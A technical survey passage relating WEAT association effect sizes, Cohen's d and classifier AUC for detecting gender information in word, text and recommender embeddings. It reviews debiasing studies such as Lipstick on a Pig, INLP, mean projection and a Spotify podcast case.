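In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers replaced the names and pronouns in letters for a medical residency programme with female ones, and language models could still predict the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Unlike an AUC, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the applicants belonged to the larger gender group.

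AUC also removes the effect of the cut-off. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that, on biographies without explicit cues, the classifier using fastText vectors correctly identified 80% of the men and 69% of the women. With GloVe vectors, it identified 73% of the men and 79% of the women. Each gap between men and women might reflect only where the cut-off fell. Their classifier also received structured data from the CVs, such as education and experience, so its score doesn't depend on the embedding alone. A baseline trained only on the structured data would show how much that data contributes.

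Because AUC is an average over pairs, it can't show which people are easy to identify. Suppose 5% of women's résumés mention a women's organization, and the rest are indistinguishable from men's. The AUC is only 0.525, but a system could identify that 5% with certainty. It could also penalize them, as a hiring model that Amazon abandoned did with résumés containing terms like "women's". A slight difference between every woman's résumé and the men's could produce the same AUC. Inspecting the highest-scoring items, or computing the AUC separately for different kinds of résumé, would distinguish the two cases.

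A classifier with a high AUC on one kind of item may not do as well on another. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and found that a linear classifier could clearly separate male from female words. When they applied the classifier's direction to occupations in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the occupation's vector often stayed on the male side despite the female pronoun.

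Nor does AUC show whether a system uses the information. Islev and colleagues derived a formula for one case, in which a model learns from past admission scores that are biased by *b* points in favour of each man and *b* points against each woman. They measured the model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for a male and a female version of the same application:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_0+2b\,\Delta$$

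Here bias₀ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores, and Δ is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man changes between the two versions. In their data Δ was 0.912, because gender is so easy to predict from the embeddings, and bias₀ was −0.67 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The model favours the male version by about 1.15 points if *b* is 1 and the female version by 0.67 points if *b* is 0, although the embedding and its AUC of 0.996 are the same in both cases.

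## How the WEAT effect size and AUC are related

An association test and a linear gender classifier both reduce each vector to a single number, then measure how far apart two groups of numbers are. When both methods compare the same two groups of items, a formula converts the WEAT effect size into an approximate AUC. Derivations without a named source are the author's own.

### WEAT uses a fixed direction

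When every vector has length 1, averaging cosines is the same as taking the dot product with the average vector, so the association score of a word *w* is

$$s(w,A,B)=w\cdot g,\qquad g=\text{mean}(A)-\text{mean}(B)$$

This is the projection of *w* onto the fixed direction of *g*, times the length of *g*. In the toy embedding, with "he" as *A* and "she" as *B*, *g* is (0.2, −0.2), so "engineer" scores 0.2 and "nurse" scores −0.2.

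Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a fairness toolkit, extends this to the whole test. The numerator of *d_W*, the difference between the mean association scores of *X* and *Y*, becomes

$$\big(\text{mean}(X)-\text{mean}(Y)\big)\cdot g$$

With "engineer" as *X* and "nurse" as *Y*, this is (1, −1) · (0.2, −0.2) = 0.4. The formula is symmetric in targets and attributes, so exchanging them leaves the numerator unchanged.

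A linear classifier also scores an item with a dot product, but its weights are fitted to best separate the labelled items. In WEAT, *g* depends only on *A* and *B*, not on *X* or *Y*.

Unlike a classifier, WEAT doesn't need a held-out test set, because *g* is not fitted to the division between *X* and *Y* and so cannot overfit it. The permutation test can reshuffle the target words thousands of times without changing *g*.

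### From *d_W* to Cohen's *d*

Suppose *X* and *Y* are the same size, and let *D* be the difference between their mean scores. Each set's mean is then *D*/2 away from the overall mean. The variance of all the scores together, σ², is the average variance within the sets plus a part that comes from the gap between them:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_w^2+\frac{D^2}{4}$$

In the eight-word example of career and family words, *D* is 0.12. The variance within the sets is 0.0020, and the gap adds 0.0036, for a total of 0.0056.

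With the population standard deviation, *d_W* is *D*/σ. Now give every word in *X* the label 1 and every word in *Y* the label 0. The correlation between labels and scores, known as the point-biserial correlation *r*, is *D*/(2σ) for sets of equal size. Therefore

$$d_W=2r$$

A correlation is always between −1 and 1, so *d_W* is always between −2 and 2. It equals 2 only if all the words in *X* have the same score and all the words in *Y* share a lower score. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limit in a different way.

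Cohen's *d* divides *D* by σ_w instead of σ. Rearranging the variance formula gives

$$d=\frac{d_W}{\sqrt{1-d_W^2/4}}$$

For the eight words, a *d_W* of 1.60 becomes Cohen's *d* of 2.68. (Statistics packages usually divide the sum of squared deviations within the sets by 6 rather than 8, which gives 2.32.) The two measures are almost the same for small effects, but they diverge quickly above 1. Cohen's thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to a *d_W* of 0.20, 0.49 and 0.74.

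The formula needs an adjustment if the software used the sample standard deviation, as the original WEAT code did and as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies. The adjustment is to multiply *d_W* by √(*N*/(*N* − 1)) before applying the formula, where *N* is the total number of target words. For 16 words, this factor is 1.033. Using the sample standard deviation also lowers the maximum effect size, to 1.94 with eight words per set and 1.87 with four. The career and family result for word2vec, 1.89, was therefore very close to the maximum.

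The limit of 2 also requires sets of equal size. If *p* and *q* are the two shares of the items, *D*²/4 becomes *pqD*² and the limit becomes 1/√(*pq*), or 3.33 when one group makes up 10% of the items. This matters for audits of users, where the numbers of men and women often differ. If Cohen's *d* is 2, moving from equal groups to a 10–90 split raises *d_W* from 1.41 to 1.71. It also lowers *r* from 0.71 to 0.51, according to the formula in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018). The AUC stays the same because it compares pairs made up of one item from each group.

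### From Cohen's *d* to AUC

If the scores in each set follow a normal distribution with variance σ_w², the difference between a random score from *X* and a random score from *Y* is also normal, with mean *D* and variance 2σ_w². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_w}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. This is the standard conversion that Salgado tabulates. Combining it with the previous formula gives the following values for sets of equal size and the population standard deviation:

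| *d_W* | Correlation *r* | Cohen's *d* | AUC if scores are normal | Lowest AUC if differences have a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | no useful limit |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.79 | no useful limit |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1.81 | 0.905 | 4.25 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

The last column uses a bound from Zhang (2026), *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*. The bound applies when the differences between random *X* and *Y* scores have a single-peaked distribution, even if it isn't normal. A *d_W* of 1.5 therefore implies fairly good separation even if the scores are skewed, but a *d_W* of 1.0 implies little unless we know something about how the scores are distributed.

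Normality matters more here than equal variances. The variance of the difference between two independent scores, one from each set, is the sum of the two sets' variances. When the sets are the same size, σ_w² is the average of those variances, so the sum is 2σ_w² even if the variances are unequal.

In the eight-word example, the formula gives an AUC of 0.97. Counting pairs gives 15 of 16, or 0.94, because the career word scores higher than the family word in every pair except "office" and "relatives". With 16 pairs and no ties, the AUC can be 15/16 or 1 but nothing in between, so the two results agree about as closely as they could.

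A single extreme word can make the formula much less accurate. Suppose the career words score 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and all four family words score 0. Every career word scores higher than every family word, so the AUC is 1. But the 0.20 inflates the standard deviation, so *d_W* is only 1.02 and the formula predicts an AUC of 0.80. Lowering the 0.20 to 0.02 would raise *d_W* to its maximum of 2 without changing the order of any pair. It is therefore better to calculate the AUC by counting correctly ordered pairs when the association scores are available, and to use the formula only for published results that give *d_W* alone.

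Converting *d_W* to AUC doesn't make a small test more reliable. With eight words per set, the AUC of a random division of the words has a standard deviation of 0.15. The 0.79 in the table is therefore about two standard deviations above chance, and a *d_W* of 1.0 is also about two above zero.

### Saturation

Near its limit, *d_W* changes little even when separation changes a lot. When *d_W* rises from 1.81 to 1.95, Cohen's *d* more than doubles, from 4.25 to 8.78. This happens because the point-biserial correlation approaches 1 as Cohen's *d* grows without bound, as *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation* describes.

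Saturation can hide the effect of a change to the embedding. When Ono and colleagues whitened the word2vec vectors, the WEAT effect size for career and family fell from 1.89 to 1.81, which looks like almost no change. If those values use the population standard deviation, Cohen's *d* fell by 26%, from 5.78 to 4.25. If they use the sample standard deviation, it fell by 41%. A drop of the same size from 0.58 to 0.50 would have lowered Cohen's *d* by only 0.09.

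AUC also saturates. Once every item in *X* scores above every item in *Y*, it stays at 1 even if the sets move further apart. So neither score can show which of two strongly gendered embeddings is more gendered. Cohen's *d* can, at least in principle, but when scores vary little within each set, a small change in σ_w changes *d* a lot. The raw difference *D* is more stable, although comparing it between models requires knowing the lengths of their *g* vectors.

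### The best linear direction

A linear classifier can use any weights *w*. Let Δ be the difference between the mean vectors of two classes, such as women's and men's biographies, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, assumed to be the same for both. The classes' mean scores then differ by *w*ᵀΔ, and the scores within each class have variance *w*ᵀΣ*w*. If the scores are normal, the AUC is

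$$\text{AUC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

The best weights make this fraction as large as possible. Let *u* = Σ^{1/2}*w*, so that the denominator becomes √2 times the length of *u*. The numerator becomes *u* · Σ^{−1/2}Δ, and a dot product of a vector of given length is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best *u* is therefore proportional to Σ^{−1/2}Δ, which means that the best *w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. Substituting it gives

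$$\text{AUC}_{\text{best}}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\right)$$

The quantity √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, which extends Cohen's *d* from single numbers to vectors. The direction Σ⁻¹Δ is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026) uses the same AUC formula to study how well brain measurements can diagnose disease.

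The direction gives more weight to dimensions on which the classes differ by a lot relative to the variation within each class. It also uses correlations between dimensions. If two dimensions usually rise and fall together but only one differs between women and men, subtracting the other removes some of the noise.

According to *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), when both classes are normal with equal covariance matrices, no non-linear combination of variables does better than the best linear one. If a neural network clearly outperforms a linear classifier on held-out data, these assumptions probably don't hold for that embedding.

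Classifiers can find different directions, but the choice of classifier may hardly affect the AUC. Zhang simulated two groups in two dimensions with equal covariance. The logistic regression direction was 2.4 degrees from Fisher's, and all the methods had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. With unequal covariances and group sizes of 80 and 320, Fisher's direction was 11.1 degrees from the one that maximizes AUC for normal data, but every method still had an AUC of about 0.93.

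Estimating Δ and Σ from limited data is a much bigger problem. In *k* dimensions, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ items per class and *v* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2, Zhang gives the average value of the estimated squared distance as

$$\frac{v}{v-k-1}\left(\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta+\frac{k(n_1+n_2)}{n_1n_2}\right)$$

Suppose an embedding has 300 dimensions and contains no information about gender, so that Δ is zero. With 500 women and 500 men, the estimated squared distance still averages 1.72, and putting that into the AUC formula gives 0.82. With only 16 words, the estimated Σ can't even be inverted in 300 dimensions. The formula for the best AUC therefore helps explain what a classifier does, but researchers still need held-out items to measure extractability.

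### When *d_W* is 0 and a classifier is nearly perfect

The numerator of *d_W* is zero whenever the difference between the target sets is at right angles to *g*. The sets can still be far apart. Suppose the toy embedding also contains two materials, with "cotton" at (−1, 0) and "granite" at (0, −1):

| Word | Vector | Association score | Sum of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
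| nurse | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 1 |
| cotton | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −1 |
| granite | (0, −1) | 0.2 | −1 |

With the two occupations as *X* and the two materials as *Y*, both sets have a mean association score of zero, so *d_W* is 0. A classifier that adds each word's coordinates still separates the sets perfectly. Four words are too few to prove much, but the same pattern would hold in a large vocabulary. If the sums for many occupations and materials were normally distributed around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC on new words would be 0.998.

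Both results are correct because occupations and materials differ greatly in this embedding but don't differ, on average, in gender association. The same arithmetic applies if the targets *X* and *Y* are men's and women's biographies and *A* and *B* are career and family words. A *d_W* of 0 and a classifier AUC near 1 would then mean that the embedding encodes gender clearly but does not associate it with career or family.

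### Why whitening brings the two directions closer

If *A* and *B* are samples of the items the classifier has to separate, such as texts by men and texts by women, *g* estimates Δ, up to sign. The classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹Δ. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, the two directions coincide when both classes vary equally in all directions, and usually differ otherwise.

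Suppose two classes differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated dimensions, but the standard deviation within the classes is 2 on the first dimension and 0.5 on the second. The difference of means, Δ = (1, 1), gives both dimensions the same weight. Scores along Δ have a within-class variance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the AUC is 0.75. Fisher's direction divides each difference by that dimension's variance, which gives (0.25, 4), so the noisier first dimension gets one-sixteenth the weight of the second. This direction is 41 degrees away from Δ and has an AUC of 0.93.

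Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5. The difference of means becomes (0.5, 2), and the variance within each class becomes 1 in both dimensions. Dividing by the variance now changes nothing, so the difference of means is the best direction, with an AUC of 0.93. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) also expresses Fisher's rule as whitening followed by a difference of means.

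The best possible AUC was 0.93 before whitening too. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (2025) points out that whitening leaves the standardized distance between the group means unchanged and only makes the best direction easier to find. WEAT can therefore give a very different result after whitening even though the same amount of information is linearly available. In practice, a classifier's AUC may also change slightly, because the effect of a penalty on large weights depends on the scale of each dimension.

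The match is only approximate for real association tests. Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance from Wikipedia text, not from the classes in the test. WEAT also rescales the whitened vectors to length 1, and means estimated from eight words per set are noisy. If *A* and *B* are career and family words while the classifier separates women from men, the two directions need not align even after whitening.

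The direction that separates classes best is also not necessarily the one that a model uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared the difference of means with the direction from logistic regression for true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. Researchers added each direction to the models' internal vectors to make the models treat false statements as true. On a scale where 1 means complete success, after training on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. These experiments didn't involve gender, but they are a good reason not to assume that a gender classifier's weights show how the model represents gender. In the two-dimensional example, Fisher's direction gives almost no weight to the first dimension, even though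 the classes differ equally on both.

### Equal means and the LEACE theorem

If the unit-length vectors in *X* and *Y* have the same mean, mean(*X*) − mean(*Y*) is the zero vector. Its dot product with any *g* is zero, so the numerator of *d_W* is zero for every pair of attribute sets. A zero for a single pair, such as "he" and "she", shows only that the difference between the target means has no component along that pair's direction, as with occupations and materials. Showing that the means are equal in 300 dimensions would take zeros for 300 attribute pairs whose directions are linearly independent.

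Removing a single gender direction may not bring WEAT to zero, partly because WEAT may measure bias along a different direction. The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues removes a principal component of word-pair differences, whereas WEAT measures along mean(*A*) − mean(*B*). Responsibly reports that this method does not eliminate the gender bias that WEAT measures in word2vec.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that two classes have equal mean vectors if and only if no linear predictor of the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss (a penalty for inaccurate predictions). This applies to logistic regression because the logarithmic loss it minimizes is convex.

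One half of the proof shows that if both classes have the same mean vector and the loss is convex, a constant prediction can do at least as well as any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, replacing all the predictions for a class with their average can't increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its prediction for the class's mean vector, so when the means are equal, every item gets the same prediction. For the other half, Belrose and colleagues show that if a constant is optimal for the logarithmic loss, the class means must be equal.

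The LEACE debiasing method uses this result. It whitens the vectors, removes the direction along which the class means differ, and reverses the whitening. For two classes, this removes one dimension. WEAT's numerator may not be exactly zero afterwards, because cosine similarity rescales each vector to length 1 and the rescaled vectors can have different means.

The theorem is about prediction loss and doesn't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose an embedding has one dimension, with nine women at 1, one woman at −9, and ten men at 0. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. But ranking people by the coordinate puts the woman above the man in 90 of the 100 woman-man pairs, an AUC of 0.9. A cut-off of 0.5 would select nine of the ten women and none of the men. Belrose and colleagues also describe equal means as equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors,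 but they define parity as equal average output, which, as the example shows, doesn't guarantee equal selection rates.

Logistic regression trained on these 20 people wouldn't find the ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the class means are equal, a fully fitted logistic regression gives every item the same score, so its AUC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. This AUC doesn't show how the classifier would perform on new data, where the means will differ slightly. If both classes are normally distributed, no such hidden ranking exists, because equal means make the AUC 0.5 in every direction, as *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) notes. Non-linear classifiers can still separate classes with equal means. For example, if women are at 1 and −1 and men are at 0, the squared coordinate separates them perfectly.

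Giving women and men equal means across a whole dataset can require their means to differ within occupations. In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, nurses make up 86% of the women but only 10% of the men. Suppose that nurses still score 1 point higher than surgeons of the same gender along some direction, and that the gap between women and men is the same in both occupations. The difference in occupations alone would put women 0.76 points above men, so for the overall means to be equal, women must score 0.76 points below men in the same occupation. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the task label and the sensitive attribute are associated, a release that keeps any linear signal for the task cannot equalize the means both overall and within each task group.

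### The two scores must separate the same items

The AUC converted from *d_W* measures how well the association scores separate *X* from *Y*. Whether that separation is related to recognizing gender depends on what *X* and *Y* contain.

In the original test of math and arts, the targets were topics and the gender words were attributes. GloVe's effect size of 1.06 used the sample standard deviation, so it corresponds to 1.09 in the population version and to an AUC of about 0.82. This means a random math word should lean more strongly toward the male terms than a random arts word about 82% of the time. It does not measure how often a classifier could tell a man's vector from a woman's. It therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the AUC of 0.996 that Islev and colleagues reported for applicants' gender, which was measured on 1,112 people rather than 16 topic words.

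The original career and family test is different because its targets were male and female names. GloVe's effect size of 1.81 becomes 1.87 in the population version, and the formula gives an AUC above 0.999. The male name probably leaned more toward career than the female name in all 64 male–female pairs. For these names, the career–family direction alone identifies gender almost perfectly.

When the targets are the two genders, a high *d_W* implies that gender is easy to extract from the target items, but a low *d_W* doesn't imply that it is hard. A linear classifier can use *g* as its weights, so the best linear AUC on those items is at least as high as the AUC along *g*. A classifier tested on new items may score below the AUC along *g* because it has to learn its weights from limited data.

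To compare the measurements fairly, a researcher can use men's and women's biographies as *X* and *Y*, and career and family texts as *A* and *B*. The researcher trains a gender classifier on some of the biographies, then calculates its AUC and the association score's AUC on the rest. The association score's AUC is the share of man–woman pairs in which the man's biography scores higher. If the AUC is 0.60 for the association score and 0.95 for the classifier, most of the information that reveals gender lies outside the career–family stereotype that the association test measures.

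## When the two measurements disagree

An association test and a gender classifier can disagree because they measure along different directions or because they score different items, and published studies contain both cases. The best-known example comes from debiasing, where researchers remove a gender direction from an embedding and then check whether gender information remains.

### Word vectors after debiasing

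Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods. The first, which Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to the Google News vectors, subtracts the gender direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, then makes those words equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". The second, GN-GloVe, trains new GloVe vectors so that most gender information ends up in the last coordinate, which users can drop. Both methods greatly reduce the projection of neutral words onto "he" minus "she".

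Gonen and Goldberg suspected that words which used to lean the same way would still resemble each other. They labelled each word male or female according to its projection onto "he" minus "she" before debiasing, leaving out words such as "mother" and "queen". They then ran three checks:

- **Classification.** They took the 2,500 words that had leaned most strongly toward each gender, trained a non-linear classifier (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000.
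- **Clustering.** An algorithm divided the 500 strongest words of each gender into two groups without seeing the labels.
- **Neighbours.** They measured what share of a word's nearest neighbours had a male or female label, and correlated this with the word's original projection.

| Check | Google News vectors, before → after | GloVe vectors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
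| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, general vocabulary | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

So little changed because most occupations have small projections onto the gender direction. If two word vectors of length 1 have projections *p* and *q* onto that direction, subtracting it lowers their dot product by *pq*. The average absolute projection of occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08, so the dot product of two typical occupations that lean the same way falls by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

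WEAT also found bias in both debiased embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three original gender tests, using male and female names to represent gender in all three. The *p*-values for the debiased Google News vectors were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for math and arts, and 0.047 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe they were 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006. The original math and science tests used terms such as "girl" and "brother" instead of names. The debiasing methods handle those terms well, so the original tests would probably have found much less bias. The single gender direction failed as a measure of bias, but an association test with different attribute words could still detect the bias. The study doesn't report effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the associations had weakened.

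### Testing the objection to the labels

Because the labels come from the original embedding, high accuracy before debiasing is almost automatic. Accuracy after debiasing could also be inflated if the method left behind part of the projection that defines the labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the principal component of ten word pairs, which isn't exactly the "he" minus "she" direction.

An experiment by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, makes leftovers of the removed projection an unlikely explanation. They labelled GloVe words in the same way and removed ten directions, one for each of ten gender pairs, including "she" and "he". This should have removed the whole projection used to assign the labels, yet a linear classifier still predicted the labels with 80.7% accuracy. It must have used other dimensions that correlate with the removed projection.

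It is harder to say whether those dimensions represent gender. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, suggest that the recovered groups might reflect something else, such as occupation types that happen to match gender stereotypes. The most female-leaning words in the Google News vectors included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier that could only tell sport from motherhood would label all four correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues see a similar weakness in the neighbour check. If science words leaned male before debiasing, "chemist" will still count as male simply because it is close to other science words.

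There is some evidence that the labels reflect stereotypes people hold. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words associated with each gender, then classified the most frequent suggestions by which word of a gender pair was closer. Pairs such as "she" and "he" gave roughly 80% to 90% accuracy. The groups also appear in more than one embedding. When Basta and colleagues clustered ELMo vectors for words from Gonen and Goldberg's lists, the clusters matched the labels for 70.1% of words. But ELMo represents topics too, so this result doesn't separate gender from topic.

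The choice of extreme words also makes the result look stronger than it would for ordinary vocabulary. Suppose that the projections follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and let *R* be the correlation between a word's removed projection and the best linear prediction of it from the remaining dimensions. A word whose projection was *z* standard deviations from zero then gets the correct label with probability

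$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{R\,|z|}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}\right)$$

The vocabulary for the Google News vectors had 26,189 words, so the 2,500 words for each gender were roughly the most extreme tenth of the vocabulary at each end. An accuracy of 88.9% on those words implies an *R* of about 0.58. With the same *R*, accuracy over the whole vocabulary would be only about 70%.

Gonen and Goldberg did not run the most useful control, which is to repeat the procedure with directions unrelated to gender. A researcher would label words by their projection onto an arbitrary direction, remove that direction and train a classifier to recover the labels. Because the dimensions of an embedding are correlated, the classifier's accuracy would probably be above 50% for these directions too, and only the additional accuracy for gender would be specific to gender. A stricter version would take its labels from people's ratings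 and put all the words on a topic, such as sport, in either the training set or the test set. The existing experiments firmly establish that debiasing leaves the old groups of words largely intact, but without these controls they don't show how much of that grouping is due to gender.

### Later debiasing experiments

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the gender label, removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. They ran it for 35 rounds on GloVe, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words.

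In Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, the alternative is a single step called mean projection. It removes only the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning vector. The results on the same data were:

| Measurement | Original | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
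| Linear classifier accuracy | 100% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Neural network accuracy | not given | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| WEAT, career and family | not given | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT, math and arts | not given | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| WEAT, science and arts | not given | −0.310 | 0.110 |

Removing one direction can therefore be enough to reduce a linear classifier to chance, if the direction comes from thousands of labelled words instead of ten pairs. This fits the LEACE theorem, since mean projection makes the two class means equal. The result also shows that a small neural network can recover gender labels more than 80% of the time even when association scores are low and a linear classifier is at chance.

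The type of non-linear classifier also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues found that an RBF support vector machine, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, predicted gender no better than chance after INLP. Anyone who ran only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

Once the main gender difference is gone, discarding dimensions can by itself reduce a WEAT score, so INLP's lower scores don't show that it removed more gender information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, and on average this lowered the career and family score to the same level as INLP. The science and arts score came close to zero, without the reversal that INLP produced.

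The most recent replication covers association tests but not classifier AUC. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed the principal components of gender-pair differences one at a time from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Direct bias fell almost to zero after they removed the first component, while WEAT fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more. The fall in direct bias is nearly automatic because the first component is the usual estimate of the gender direction. The uneven WEAT results are more informative and support the view that a few word pairs don't capture every gender association. Removing more components also changed words' nearest neighbours, so the extra steps damaged the embedding without reliably lowering WEAT.

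Klein and colleagues found that gender information was similarly spread over several dimensions in their Dutch BERT model. A linear classifier could clearly separate gender starting around the 20th pass through the training data.

### Podcast recommendation at Spotify

Beattie and colleagues used the classifier and the association test to score different items. They studied a neural network that selects candidate podcasts for each listener and learns a vector for every user and every podcast. They trained it once with the user's gender as an input and once without. The evaluation data consisted of 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and 31,181 English-language podcasts.

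The target sets were true-crime podcasts, whose listeners are disproportionately women, and sports podcasts, whose listeners are disproportionately men. The attribute sets were the vectors of female and male users. Beattie and colleagues renamed the steps of WEAT. They called a podcast's association score its entity attribute association (EAA), the sum of these scores for a genre the group score (GEAA), and the difference between the two sums the differential score (DEAA). They used the DEAA in a permutation test and calculated the effect size in the same way as *d_W*.

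They also defined R-RIPA, the average cosine between a set of podcasts and a gender direction. Despite the name, it ignores vector length, which the original RIPA keeps. They found the direction in three ways:

- **Centroid difference:** subtract the average vector of one gender's users from that of the other.
- **Classifier weights:** train a linear support vector classifier to predict users' gender and use its weights.
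- **Principal component:** pair each male user with a female user and take the first principal component of the differences.

The principal component failed one of Beattie and colleagues' three significance tests. Users' vectors were no more closely related to it than random vectors were, and its cosine with every other gender direction was 0.11 or less. This happened because the researchers had to pair users at random. Subtracting "woman" from "man" cancels most of what the words share, but the difference between a male football fan and a female opera lover mostly reflects their tastes, so the component follows the main variation in taste among users. A centroid difference avoids the problem because individual tastes average out.

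Removing gender from training had very different effects on the measurements:

| Measurement | Items scored | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifier accuracy | Users' own vectors | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy from listening history | Average of each user's top three podcasts | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Difference between genres (DEAA) | Podcasts | 612 | 481 |
| Effect size | Podcasts | 1.81 | 1.78 |

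The large fall in accuracy and the nearly constant effect size are compatible. Users' vectors no longer contained their recorded gender, so their gender was harder to predict. But the podcasts' positions depend on who listens to them, and the listening data had not changed. Without the gender input, predicting gender from a user's vector worked about as well as predicting it from three podcasts in their history.

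The two methods agree when both score podcasts. Beattie and colleagues applied the classifier they had trained on users to the podcasts themselves. It labelled 91% of sports podcasts male whether or not the recommender had received gender as an input, and the share of true-crime podcasts labelled female rose from 87% to 89%. These results are consistent with the association test, whose effect size hardly changed.

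The scores shrank by 22% for sports podcasts and 19% for true-crime podcasts, which the effect size does not show. Because the effect size was almost constant, the standard deviation must have shrunk by a similar proportion. The effect size, *d_W*, was also near its limit, where it responds little to changes in separation; for genres of equal size, Cohen's *d* would have fallen from 4.25 to 3.90. So the podcasts moved closer to neutral in absolute terms, but the two genres remained almost as distinct relative to the spread of their scores. The absolute change could matter for a recommender that ranks by similarity if other differences between podcasts did not shrink as well.

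The choice of direction affected the results too. With the classifier's weights as the direction, R-RIPA's effect size rose from 1.69 to 1.77 after gender was removed, even though the classifier had become less accurate. With the centroid difference, it fell from 1.81 to 1.78. Removing gender also brought the classifier's direction closer to the centroid difference (the cosine rose from 0.79 to 0.89). This is probably because the first classifier relied on traces of the gender input that had little to do with podcasts, while the second had to rely on taste.

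The study reports accuracy, not AUC. Its sample was half women and half men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier's scores are normal with equal variances and the cut-off lies halfway between the two means, accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where *d* is Cohen's *d*, and an accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. The overall accuracy from listening history also doesn't show how the errors shifted between groups. Without gender in training, the share of women misclassified fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men misclassified rose from 15.7% to 23.7%. Moving the cut-off could cause this shift without changing AUC.

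### Stronger models can score higher on both

The two kinds of score can also rise together. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) compared 19 text-embedding models, 13 of which had a rank on MTEB, a standard benchmark for such models. Its AUC measures how well a single direction separates 20 female terms, such as "she" and "aunt", from their male counterparts. These words are gendered by definition, so a high AUC shows only that the model represents the concept of gender.

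To measure bias, Uriot projected occupations onto the same direction and correlated the projections with ten volunteers' ratings of how male or female each occupation seemed. Uriot repeated the procedure for age and wealth. Averaged over the three concepts, better-ranked models tended to have higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.76) and stronger bias (0.79).

The AUC values are probably too high. Uriot took several principal components of the word-pair differences and kept whichever had the highest AUC on the same 40 words. With 20 words per gender, the AUC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the best of several such directions would often score well above 0.5. Measuring AUC on words not used to choose the direction would give a fairer figure. The study sensibly treats any AUC below 0.8 as a warning that the bias score is unreliable.

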